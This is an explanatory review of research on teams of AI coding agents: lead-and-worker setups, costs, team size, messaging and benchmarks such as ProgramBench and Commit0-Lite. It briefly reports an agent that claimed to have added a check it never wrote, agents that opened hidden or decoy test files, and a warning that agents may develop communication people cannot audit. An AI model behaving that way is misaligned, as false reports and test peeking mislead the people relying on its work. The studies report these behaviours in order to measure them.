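Implementers added very little new information. A lead with sixteen implementers explored the program for no longer than a lead with two, then cut the same plan into smaller pieces. The average assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400, or about 70 words. Each implementer ran the original program only about once, so it had little chance to learn anything its assignment left out.

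Luna's share of source code edits rose from 54% with two implementers to 85% with sixteen. The lead's final checking did not increase to match. The lead ran the original program five or six times after the last report came in, whether it had two pieces of code to combine or sixteen.

Conflicting edits don't explain the plateau. Implementers wrote to the same file in only 0.1% of cases, so these teams avoided the problem that nearly made Cursor's old swarm fail.

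As the team grew from two verifiers to sixteen, the average number of times each verifier ran the original program fell from 8.1 to 4.7, but the team's total rose from about 16 runs to 75. The lead made the most edits in response to the verifiers' reports when it had four verifiers, and the reward also peaked at that size. Finding a fault doesn't raise the reward unless the lead fixes it, and a lead with sixteen reports apparently fixed no more than a lead with four.

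This explanation of the plateau is plausible, but the logs aren't enough to determine which part of it matters most. When the researchers added implementers, they divided the code into more pieces and also gave more of it to a weak model. The program might have kept improving if all sixteen implementers had been Sol, or if the lead had been told to test every piece it received, which would be easy to try.

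### Identifying the expensive team

According to the paper's abstract, the 17-agent team cost 70% less than "a strong homogeneous 5-agent team" and scored only 1.4 points lower. The 17 agents are the Sol lead and its sixteen Luna planners. The researchers don't identify the all-Sol team they used for comparison, either in the text or in the caption of the chart that shows this result. The caption narrows the options by describing all the teams as asynchronous and saying that the lead of each all-Sol team chose the number of workers, but identifying the exact team requires the results tables.

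The 70% saving is very unlikely to be relative to the all-Sol planning-only team, though that would be the natural comparison because it uses its workers at the same stage. That team scored 0.636 for $1.24 per task, and 70% less would be $0.37. The guided Sol agent alone cost slightly more than that, and a Sol lead with sixteen workers could hardly have cost less.

The all-Sol full-workflow team fits much better. It scored 0.632 for $2.55. A score 1.4 points lower is 0.618, which agrees with the 7.1% gain over the single agent, and a cost 70% lower is about $0.77. The paper also describes the 17-agent team as roughly four times as efficient, which gives another check. Over 200 tasks, the efficiencies in points per $100 are

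17-agent team: 4.1 points / $77 ≈ 5.3 per $100

all-Sol full-workflow team: 5.5 points / $434 ≈ 1.3 per $100

The ratio is about 4.2. With the all-Sol planning-only team as the comparison, it would be only about 1.6.

The comparison is therefore almost certainly with the full-workflow team, but this is an inference, as is the $0.77 figure. The phrase "5-agent team" doesn't help settle which team is meant, because, counting the lead, the planning-only team averaged 4.6 agents and the full-workflow team averaged 5.5.

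### What the 17-agent team saves against other baselines

Much of the 70% saving comes from using the expensive full-workflow team as the baseline. In the second experiment, an all-Sol team with planning-only guidance did as well as that team at half the cost. The table compares the 17-agent team, which scored 0.618 and cost $0.77, with four alternatives. All the teams in it are asynchronous.

| Alternative | Reward | Cost per task | 17-agent team's reward | 17-agent team's cost |
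|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All-Sol team, full workflow | 0.632 | $2.55 | 1.4 points lower | 70% lower |
| All-Sol team, planning only | 0.636 | $1.24 | 1.8 points lower | 38% lower |
| Sol lead with three or four Luna planners | 0.605 | $0.50 | 1.3 points higher | 54% higher |
| Single Sol agent, full-workflow guidance | 0.577 | $0.38 | 4.1 points higher | about twice as high |

Moving from the full-workflow team to the 17-agent team saves a customer $1.78 per task. Of that, $1.31 comes from no longer using workers after the planning stage, a change that requires no Luna workers and doesn't reduce the reward. Only the remaining $0.47, about a quarter of the saving, comes from replacing a few Sol planners with sixteen Luna ones, which lowers the reward by 1.8 points.

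The customer could also start with a cheap team of three or four Luna planners and expand it to sixteen. This adds 1.3 points for 27 cents, or about 21 cents a point. Giving the small team Sol planners instead would cost about as much per point. The first few Luna planners cost far less per point, adding 2.4 points for about two cents in a blocking team.

A customer with many programs to rebuild may not need the 17-agent team. The customer could give half the programs to the blocking all-Sol planning-only team (0.634 reward for $1.12) and half to a blocking Sol lead with three or four Luna planners (0.601 for $0.40). The average reward would be 0.6175 and the average cost $0.76, practically the same as for the 17-agent team.

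The 17-agent team belongs on the study's frontier because no other single team in the results tables scores as high for as little money. It best suits a customer with one program and less than a dollar to spend on it. A blocking version might be even cheaper, since blocking cut the smaller mixed planning team's cost by 20% for almost the same reward, but the researchers didn't test one.

### How the saving depends on prices

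The saving also depends on how much cheaper Luna is than Sol. At the prices in the study, Sol cost 20 times as much as Luna for reading and about 17 times as much for writing.

The paper doesn't divide the 17-agent team's cost between the Sol lead and the sixteen Luna planners, so the split below is a rough estimate. The three or four planners in the smaller team probably cost two or three cents in total, so sixteen would cost about ten cents, leaving about 67 cents for the lead. Part of that pays for reading the planners' reports. At four characters per token, their 75,000 characters come to about 19,000 tokens. Reading them once costs 7.5 cents, and each later step adds another 0.75 cents. Over twenty steps, the reports would add more to the lead's cost than the planners cost to run.

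On this estimate, making the workers free would save only another ten cents. If Luna's price doubled, the team would cost about 87 cents, still 66% less than the full-workflow team and 30% less than the all-Sol planning-only team. But the team would cost more than the planning-only team if the price gap shrank much further. If the workers used the same number of tokens at the price of Terra, OpenAI's middle model, they would cost about a dollar, bringing the team's total to $1.67, compared with $1.24 for the planning-only team.

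OpenAI had already replaced both models when Cohere's paper came out. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that from 22 September GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, at most half as much as GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI told Franzen that the new prices were permanent. But the price of GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotional offer, which OpenAI's price list guaranteed only until 21 November.

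If the new models used the same numbers of tokens as the old ones, the 17-agent team would cost about 38 cents per task and the full-workflow team about $1.27. The saving would still be 70%, but that would be only 89 cents per task instead of $1.78. Lower prices therefore weaken the case for cheap workers even when the ratio between the models' prices stays the same. The all-Sol planning-only team scores 1.8 points higher than the 17-agent team. Those points cost a customer an extra 47 cents at the old prices and would cost about 24 cents at the new ones, but they are worth as much to the customer as before.

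Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November at the same $2 and $10. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists its price for rereading stored text as $0.10 per million tokens. GPT-6 Luna's price is $0.01, so Sol now costs ten times as much as Luna for stored text, down from twenty. Agents spend much of their budget on rereading their own histories, so the lower price makes Sol workers somewhat more competitive.

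The price gap is much wider for a customer who wants OpenAI's strongest model as the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. Replacing Astra workers with Luna ones would save a lot of money per worker, but the Astra lead would still be expensive and might gain less from having workers. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, workers added much less to GPT-6.1 Sol than they had to GPT-5.6 Sol.

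OpenAI also lists a charge of $5 per million tokens for storing new text with GPT-5.6 Sol, a quarter more than the normal price of reading it. Cohere's calculations leave this charge out. Samway and colleagues write that OpenAI charges only the discounted price for reading the text again. If the storage charge applied to their runs, all their Sol costs are a little too low, but the percentages would hardly change because Sol accounts for most of every team's bill in the table above.

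### Leads did not build large teams on their own

The earlier experiments capped teams at five workers, so no lead could have built a team of seventeen. Raising the cap to twenty in ten settings mostly increased costs without clearly improving the reward, and the number of workers explains why so little changed.

Under the higher cap, leads with minimal guidance started at most 0.7 more workers per task. Leads with full-workflow guidance started 2.2 to 3.0 more but went back to earlier workers 2.0 to 2.9 fewer times, so the total number of assignments changed by no more than 0.9. In the converter example, the lead would send a new worker to test how the program handles damaged files, although an earlier worker had already studied them. The new worker would have to learn the program from scratch, which may explain some of the extra cost.

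The ten settings are five combinations of models, each with minimal and full-workflow guidance. They leave out planning-only teams, the only kind that benefited from growing. Planning-only leads with Sol had used fewer than four of their five places on average, so they probably wouldn't have used sixteen under a higher cap. A customer who wants sixteen planners has to ask for them. The lead can't be expected to see that they are good value, since nothing in its prompt indicates that its workers are cheap.

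### Up to 1,024 agents without a lead

Cohere stopped at sixteen workers, all reporting to one lead. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) removed the lead. They gave up to 1,024 identical agents the same prompt and let them organize the work among themselves.

An agent in the system first reads what the others have done and tries out the original program. It then claims a piece of work on a shared notice board, studies how the original behaves in that area, writes the code and compares its version with the original on the same inputs. Finally, it merges its code into the common version, resolves any conflicts and looks for the next piece of work. The board also holds short notes on facts agents have confirmed and approaches that have failed, so that others don't repeat the work.

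Zhan and colleagues tested this on the five ProgramBench tasks on which leading models scored lowest, including the PHP interpreter, FFmpeg and pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Every agent was GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, and each team had six hours. On average, a single agent passed 19.3% of the tests, eight agents passed 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. On pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

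The larger teams also made progress sooner. On pandoc, the 128-agent team had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, when only about 60 of its agents had started, because the system launched one every thirty seconds. The 32-agent team took an hour to reach that level, and the eight-agent team an hour and a half. The single agent had not reached it after two hours.

Zhan and colleagues tried to make the comparison with the single agent fair. A lone agent rarely keeps working for six hours, so whenever it stopped, they told it there was always more to do and sent it back to test new inputs. But we can't conclude much about programs in general from only five, and only pandoc had a team of 1,024.

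These results suggest that Cohere's plateau at four implementers comes from the way its teams worked, not from a general limit on parallel coding. In the Microsoft teams, every agent that wrote code also investigated the original program, whereas Cohere's implementers barely ran it. The Microsoft agents also checked and merged their own work, so no single lead had to combine everything. In the 32-agent run on the PHP interpreter, one agent found an input that broke code several others had already approved. Those agents withdrew their approval, the author fixed the fault, and the code went through review again before another agent merged it. The Microsoft agents were also Sol instead of Luna and had hours instead of minutes, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered most.

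They also help explain Cohere's finding that teams gained least on hard programs. Eight Sol agents with six hours added only 1.4 points on the five hardest tasks, so a small team seems to help little with programs this large, even with plenty of time. The larger gains came with 32 agents or more.

Zhan and colleagues don't report costs in dollars. Based on the launch schedule, the 1,024 agents worked for a total of about 4,800 hours if none stopped early, roughly 800 times as long as the single agent. The guided Sol agent in Cohere's study spent about 15 cents a minute. At that rate, the largest team would have cost about $44,000 to rebuild one program, and the single agent about $55. The true figures could be very different, because Zhan's agents used a higher effort setting, kept much longer histories and may have spent a lot of time waiting for programs to run. But even if the estimate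 is several times too high, the last 896 agents cost thousands of dollars and added 4.1 points.

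## Fifth experiment: letting agents message each other

In the earlier experiments, a worker could report to the lead only by finishing its assignment. If a worker studying the file converter discovered within a minute that the manual was wrong about dates, nobody else on the team would learn this until the worker's final report. In another set of runs, Samway and colleagues gave every agent a `send_message` tool for contacting any other agent that was still working, and a tool for listing those agents. The teams were asynchronous, so the lead could exchange messages with its workers while they ran.

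As before, the harness delivered every worker's final report to the lead, and the whole team shared one set of files. The messaging tool only let workers update the lead before they finished, let the lead redirect a worker mid-job, and let workers talk to each other.

The table shows the teams with full-workflow guidance. The last column compares each team with the same team without the tool and gives a 95% interval.

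| Team | Messages per task, worker to lead | Lead to worker | Worker to worker | Workers' questions answered | Workers' calls that failed | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All-Sol | 14.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 74% | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol lead, Luna workers | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 16% | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| All-Terra | 11.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 28% | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra lead, Luna workers | 12.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 20% | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
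| All-Luna | 10.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9% | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

No team clearly benefited from messaging. The all-Sol team's score barely changed, and the all-Terra team's loss could be due to chance, but all three teams with Luna workers did worse. The all-Luna team's score fell 7.1 points, from 0.402 to about 0.331, which is below the 0.374 of a single guided Luna agent. With minimal guidance, it lost 4.4 points.

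### What the agents wrote to each other

In the all-Sol team, 84% of the messages went from workers to the lead and only 4% from one worker to another. With minimal guidance, the median report from a Sol worker came 82% of the way through its run, shortly before the lead would have received the final report anyway. With full-workflow guidance, the median report came 61% of the way through, and the messages contained interim findings, failed checks, questions and proposals for how pieces of code should connect.

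The most common question was where to find the original program after a worker's build had overwritten it. Only the lead's instructions include the location of the spare copy. One more sentence in the workers' standing prompt would have made the question unnecessary, so some of the messages only made up for a gap in the setup.

Sol leads usually answered Sol workers within seconds. They answered far fewer questions from Luna workers, but the researchers' counting method may exaggerate the difference. A question counted as answered only if the lead wrote to that worker before the worker sent anything else. If a worker asked a question and sent a progress note ten seconds later, the question would count as unanswered, even if the lead replied right after the note.

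The researchers also tried telling workers to "treat other active agents as collaborators within a shared workspace". This raised the number of messages between Sol workers from 0.7 to 1.0 per task and had almost no effect on Luna workers.

### Why teams with Luna workers lost points

The harness rejected about half of the Luna workers' messages, usually because the worker had put the recipient's name in the wrong field or written to an agent that did not exist, such as `agent_lead`. Each rejected call used tokens and a step without delivering a message. Part of the loss may therefore come from Luna's errors in using this tool rather than from communication itself.

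But failed calls can't explain the whole loss. They were about equally common in the three teams with Luna workers, yet the loss grew from 1.3 points under a Sol lead to 3.5 under Terra and 7.1 under Luna. The messages that did arrive seem to have hurt weaker leads more. Samway and colleagues note that reports reaching an asynchronous lead in the middle of its work use up context and may disrupt its plan. A dozen extra messages would add to both problems, though the researchers did not test this explanation. Repeating the experiment with a harness that forwarded messages for `agent_lead` to the lead would show how much of the loss came from the failed calls.

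The researchers caution that their harness gave agents a messaging tool but no incentive to use it, and that on ProgramBench the lead can still keep track of the whole job. They expect direct communication to matter more on projects too large for any single agent to follow, but warn that agents might develop ways of communicating that people find hard to audit. Their result is good evidence against adding private messages to a small team that already reports to a lead, but much weaker evidence about teams that can coordinate only through messages.

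### Two agents without a lead

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested that situation. Its benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents have to add different features to the same code. In one example, the first agent changes what happens to an image after the program saves it, while the second adds an automatic backup whenever saving would replace an existing file, so both have to edit the same saving code. The agents work in separate copies of the code, can't see each other's files, and can coordinate only by sending messages. At the end, the benchmark merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

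A single GPT-5 agent given both features succeeded on 48% of the tasks, while two GPT-5 agents given one feature each succeeded on 28%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47% and 26%. Khatua and colleagues then switched off messaging, which had taken up to a fifth of the agents' steps. For four of the five models, this led to significantly more conflicts when the benchmark merged the two agents' changes, but no model's success rate changed significantly.

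The researchers explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. Messages helped a pair agree on who would change which lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% of the other pairs. But one pair divided the lines perfectly and still failed because the agents never discussed which values their code should use.

This may help explain why messaging helped Cohere's stronger teams so little. When a lead assigns workers separate files, they rarely edit the same code, so messages have few conflicts left to prevent.

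Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but did not account for the code its partner would write. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had no way to look at the file, as the lead can in Cohere's shared sandbox. The remaining 26% were failures in the communication itself, such as unanswered questions.

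On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent brought another feature that also had to work. If the features were independent and equally hard, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination got harder with more agents, but this was a small experiment.

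In the version of the study for a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for the agents. This suggests that the difficulty of working without seeing each other's code doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are old models by now, so current agents may well do better.

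### A rounding rule that nobody owned

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) of University College London measured what agents do while they coordinate. They recorded 1,902 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on small Python tasks and turned each run into a network. The nodes are agents and files, and each link is either a message from one agent to another or an instance of an agent reading or writing a file.

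One task shows that agents can discuss a problem without solving it. A program calculates invoices in eight steps, and the team has to round the amounts correctly. Under the instructions, the tax step passes the tax on unrounded and the final step rounds everything once at the end. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs, because one agent owned both steps. With eight agents, each owned one step, and all ten runs failed over the rounding even though the agents discussed it every time.

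A lead could prevent this failure by reading both instructions and settling the rule before it assigns any code. Cohere's implementation-only guidance tells leads to do this kind of work, but it helps only if the lead notices that the two steps are connected.

Calling an agent the coordinator did not help. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator, without changing its tools or what it knew. In a later set of runs with eight agents, two of which held contradictory rules, teams without a coordinator succeeded in 69 of 91 runs and teams with one in 69 of 93. The coordinators did not become centers of communication either. Cohere's leads have advantages that these coordinators lacked, because only the leads receive the full task, start the workers and get their reports.

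### Messages or shared files

Destefanis and Aste also compared messages with files. When they split one specification among the agents, the number of messages rose from 6 per run with two agents to 71 with eight. Much of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time. The eight-agent team also had more agents than parts of the specification, and the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

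Requiring those teams to coordinate through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42% with eight agents. An agent can write a fact in a file once for everyone to read, whereas it may have to repeat a private message to each teammate. But the same rule raised the number of tokens by about 10% on a task where each agent processed the previous agent's output. Those agents already passed their work along in files, so the rule only gave them more to write.

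Cohere's worker agents shared a set of files from the start, so they could already exchange information with less overhead than private messages. This is another reason to expect little benefit from messaging, although Samway and colleagues don't report how much workers learned from each other's files.

The network study has two weaknesses. Agents could open the hidden tests in the main runs, and did so in 234 of them. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important comparisons in 244 runs with decoys in place of the tests. Agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of these runs, but the findings on coordinators and on the switch from messages to files still held. The amount of messaging also varied greatly between sessions, with one setup averaging 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another, using the same model and prompts. Cohere averaged its message counts over 200 programs,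 which makes them less sensitive to such variation than a test on one task.

### Assigning work or letting agents claim it

Mieczkowski and colleagues, whose comparison of agent teams with computer networks came up at the start, also tested whether tasks should be assigned at all. They gave teams of up to five agents a set of coding tasks. In some teams, each agent started with fixed assignments. In the others, the agents talked among themselves and claimed tasks as they went.

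| Median result | Fixed assignments | Agents claim tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that organized themselves were typically slower than a single agent. They sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent talked but finished nothing. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote another agent's finished file, or started writing a function before the code it depended on existed. Adding agents to these teams increased their token use but not their speed.

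Self-organization had one advantage, which was that agents spent less time waiting because they could pick up unfinished tasks when another agent was slow. This saved only about a second per round, but it could matter more on long jobs, where one agent may hold up the team for minutes.

These results support Cohere's decision to use a lead agent, but the researchers knew in advance which functions depended on which others. A lead that has to work this out for itself can divide the work badly, and its workers then have to keep to that division.

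The failures may also come from the lack of a good procedure rather than the lack of a lead. The Microsoft teams of up to 1,024 agents had no lead either, but they had a shared notice board and a review process. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, DeLM, in which agents take tasks from a common queue and publish their findings for all the others to use. Its developers report that this makes agents more accurate and faster on long tasks. A shared record would be a better test of communication between Cohere's workers than private messages were, because a planner could read what the others had found without knowing whom to ask.

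## Claude and Gemini teams, and a second benchmark

Samway and colleagues also ran smaller tests with five models from Anthropic and Google, and with a second benchmark, Commit0-Lite. In every Claude and Gemini team, the lead and the workers used the same model, so the researchers measured the benefit of cheap workers, including the 70% saving, only with GPT-5.6.

A mixed Claude team would probably save much less. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheap model in the tests, costs a fifth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Luna costs about a twentieth as much as Sol. Working alone with full-workflow guidance, Haiku also made about 170 tool calls per task, compared with 56 for Opus, so the Haiku agent cost $1.47 and the Opus agent $2.47. An all-Haiku planning team cost about $2.35, almost as much as the single Opus agent.

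### Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 on all 200 tasks

The researchers ran each Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 setup once on the whole of ProgramBench. The table shows most of the Opus results.

| Opus 4.7 setup | Workers per task | Workers' share of tokens | Reward | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent, minimal guidance | 0 | 0% | 0.51 | $2.81 |
| Single agent, full-workflow guidance | 0 | 0% | 0.49 | $2.47 |
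| Blocking team, minimal guidance | 0.3 | 22% | 0.51 | $2.70 |
| Blocking team, planning only | 0.6 | 5% | 0.52 | $3.67 |
| Blocking team, implementation only | 0.1 | 3% | 0.51 | $2.93 |
| Blocking team, verification only | 1.6 | 7% | 0.53 | $4.64 |
| Blocking team, full workflow | 1.3 | 21% | 0.56 | $4.93 |
| Asynchronous team, full workflow | 0.8 | 8% | 0.54 | $4.09 |

Opus rarely delegated. Even with the full-workflow prompt, it used only about one worker per task, compared with about five for Sol. With minimal guidance, the Opus teams did no better than the single agent (a difference of 0.1 points, ± 2.2). With full-workflow guidance, the asynchronous team scored 4.3 points higher than the guided single agent at 1.7 times its cost, and the blocking team scored 6.3 points higher at 2.0 times its cost.

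None of these setups was good value compared with Sol. The best Opus team scored 0.56 for $4.93, while a single guided Sol agent scored 0.577 for $0.38. Cohere's cost figures for Claude include a charge for storing text that its figures for OpenAI leave out, but that can't explain a thirteenfold difference.

Haiku's leads started between 2.5 and 4.9 workers per task, but every Haiku team scored 0.4 to 4.1 points below the matching single agent and cost roughly twice as much. The blocking full-workflow team took 41 minutes per task, compared with 17 for the single agent. Haiku's guided single agent scored 0.37, about the same as Luna's, which cost one cent.

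### How much Opus's workers contributed

The teams gained 4.3 to 6.3 points, which seems large given that workers produced only 8% to 21% of the tokens. Part of the gain comes from the baseline, a single Opus agent with full-workflow guidance. That guidance raised the reward of every GPT-5.6 agent working alone, but the single Opus agent did slightly worse with it. A customer would therefore use Opus without the long prompt, and compared with that agent, the asynchronous team gained only two or three points and the blocking team four or five.

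Much of the remaining gain may come from extra work by the lead. If the workers' share of the cost was close to their share of the tokens, the workers in the asynchronous team cost about $0.33 per task and the lead cost about $3.76, which is $1.29 more than the guided single agent. By this estimate, the lead's extra work accounts for about four fifths of the added cost in the asynchronous team and nearly three fifths in the blocking one.

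Results from the teams with minimal guidance also suggest this, since their workers produced 22% to 24% of the tokens without any gain in reward. The blocking full-workflow team used its workers more than the asynchronous one and scored two points higher, so the workers may have helped, but each team ran only once and the difference could be due to chance.

To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a single Opus agent that kept working until it had spent as much as the team. Lyu and colleagues tried something similar with the newer Opus 5.5 on the database schema tool from their GPT-5.6 Sol experiments. The single agent stopped after an hour and passed 81.7% of the tests. When they made it continue for four hours, it passed 91.1%.

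### Three more models on 30 tasks

Samway and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a random sample of ten easy, ten medium and ten hard ProgramBench tasks. On the same sample, the GPT-5.6 teams started 3.1 to 5.0 workers per task and gained 2.6 to 8.9 points.

Opus 4.8 delegated more than Opus 4.7 and gained 5.9 points with an asynchronous full-workflow team, at 2.3 times the cost of a single agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash started 4.8 workers per task under the same conditions and scored 0.6 points lower than it did alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash started 1.3 workers per task with minimal guidance and about 4.7 with full-workflow guidance. Its blocking teams gained 2.1 and 3.1 points.

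Thirty tasks are too few to measure such small differences. For the Opus 4.7 team with minimal guidance, the interval on 200 tasks was ± 2.2 points. If results varied as much from task to task, the interval on 30 tasks would be about ± 5.7 points. The gain for Opus 4.8 is barely larger than that, and both Gemini 3.8 Flash gains are well within it.

The sample also has a larger share of hard tasks than the full benchmark. Lyu and colleagues count 18 hard tasks among the 200. If Cohere used the same ratings, hard tasks make up 9% of the benchmark and a third of the sample. Cohere's teams generally gained least on hard tasks, so these models might have gained more on all 200.

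Samway and colleagues conclude that extra agents help only when the lead chooses to delegate and can use what its workers return. Haiku's results fit this conclusion, since its leads delegated freely and gained nothing. Opus 4.7 fits less well because it improved while delegating little.

### One Python file or the original language

The models also differed in which programming languages they used and how many files they wrote. Single GPT-5.6 agents mostly wrote Python and typically submitted one source file. Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 tried to use the original language in 69% to 82% of tasks. On the 30-task sample, Opus 4.8 and both Gemini models split their programs into a median of five to seven files even when working alone. GPT-5.6 teams with full-workflow guidance still used Python but wrote a median of three files.

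The models' working habits may affect which stage benefits from workers. Yang and colleagues, who built ProgramBench, found that GPT 5.4 usually wrote nearly all its code in a single edit, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never changed an existing file. The Claude models alternated between running the original program and writing code. Early reports from planners are especially useful to a lead that writes everything at once, because it needs as much information as possible beforehand, while one that keeps experimenting as it writes can discover an odd case later.

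If so, part of the advantage of planning in Cohere's main experiments could come from the way GPT models write programs. Opus 4.7's verification-only teams scored slightly higher than its planning-only teams, but the planning leads started only about one worker for every two tasks, so this comparison hardly tests the idea. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, does use workers late. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares three commercial coding agents and finds that the last worker typically finished at the very end of a run in Claude Code and 83% of the way through in OpenAI's Codex. It attributes some of Claude Code's late delegation to review stages.

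Using more files does not always help, since the lead has to combine what its workers write. Lyu and colleagues found one case where it seemed to help. On a program for viewing differences between files, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines of code in one file, while a team used 22 files and scored clearly higher, even at equal cost. But on a compiler, a similar team finished 20 points below the single agent, partly because its lead added an error check that rejected valid programs.

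### Commit0-Lite supplies the plan

The second benchmark comes from *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Cornell and Cohere. They took 54 Python libraries, emptied the body of every public function and deleted the private functions. An agent has to fill in the missing code so that the library passes its tests. Commit0-Lite is a subset of 16 libraries with fewer functions to write.

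If the file converter were a Commit0 task, the agent would receive all the converter's files, with a named but empty function for reading each format and another for writing it. It would also get the documentation and the tests, which it could run any number of times. ProgramBench provides neither this layout nor the tests.

On Commit0-Lite, implementation-only guidance was the best of the three single-stage prompts in eight of the ten settings that Samway and colleagues tried, and planning-only guidance was never clearly the best. They explain that the agent receives empty functions, which already divide the work, and tests, which make the work easy to check. Most of what remains is to write many separate functions, which several workers can do at once.

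This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers ran each configuration once, and the average rises by more than six points if a single library goes from failing every test to passing them all. Sol already scores perfectly on 12 of the 16 libraries, so a single Sol agent or a team with Sol can improve very little. In 2024, the best model Zhao and colleagues tested passed 29% of the tests. Some of the progress since then may come from memorization, because the libraries are public and models have probably seen them in training.

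The eight wins out of ten are also weaker evidence than the count suggests, because all ten settings use the same 16 libraries. A few libraries that happen to suit parallel coding could determine the outcome of most comparisons. Samway and colleagues call the differences directional and report them only in an appendix.

There is independent evidence that parallel implementers can help on this benchmark. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) used a manager and four programmers. The manager works out how the files depend on each other and assigns a piece of code only when everything it needs is ready. Each programmer works in a separate copy of the library, runs the relevant tests and then merges the result into the shared version. A programmer whose changes conflict with another's has to fix the conflict.

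| Model | Single agent's score | Team's score | Team's cost relative to the single agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 4.3 times |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 times |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 2.9 times |

The team could take many more steps than the single agent, but Geng and Neubig found that doubling the single agent's limit barely helped and sometimes lowered its score. The teams also took longer and cost more. These results show that implementers can be useful when an agent starts with tests and a plan, although Geng and Neubig did not compare implementers with planners or verifiers.

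### Workers at the bottleneck

Samway and colleagues draw a general rule from the two benchmarks, that extra workers help most at the stage that limits progress. On ProgramBench that stage is finding out what the program does, and on Commit0-Lite it is writing the code. By this rule, a company replacing an old system that nobody understands should have extra workers explore it, while one with a detailed design and good tests should have them write code.

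Two benchmarks can suggest such a rule but not establish it. They differ in several ways at once, including the size of the programs, whether the agent sees the tests, and how familiar the code is from training. The explanation also came after the results. If the bottleneck is defined as whichever stage gained most from workers, the rule is true by definition and a customer can't use it in advance.

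Cohere could test the rule by changing one thing at a time. It could give agents on ProgramBench a file layout with empty functions, then the tests, and see whether the best stage changes from planning to implementation. The model probably matters too, since workers in the later stages of ProgramBench helped all-Terra teams but not all-Sol teams.

### Newer models

By December 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 versions of Sol, and Anthropic had moved on to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, a ranking by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the older Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as fallbacks that finish tasks when another model refuses on safety grounds.

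No one appears to have repeated Cohere's comparison of stages with these newer models. The closest work is by Lyu and colleagues, who used the worker features built into Codex and Claude Code and let the lead decide what to delegate. The table shows the average share of tests passed on randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks (30 for the Sol models and 10 for Opus).

| Model | Single agent | Team | Team's cost relative to the single agent |
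|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |
| Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 95.5% | 3.1 times |

More than half of the gain for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from one program, on which the single agent passed 13% of the tests and the team passed 88%. Opus 5.5 used workers more selectively than Opus 4.7 had. It started 4 to 13 workers on four of the ten programs and gained 13 to 19 points on three of those. On the other six programs, it started at most two workers and the scores barely changed.

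The drop in the gain on the 16 hard programs, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, is also uncertain. The random sample includes ten of those programs, and their median gain there rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.6 with GPT-6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Two runs of the same GPT-5.6 Sol setup differed by about seven points per program, so it is too early to say that better models make teams unnecessary.

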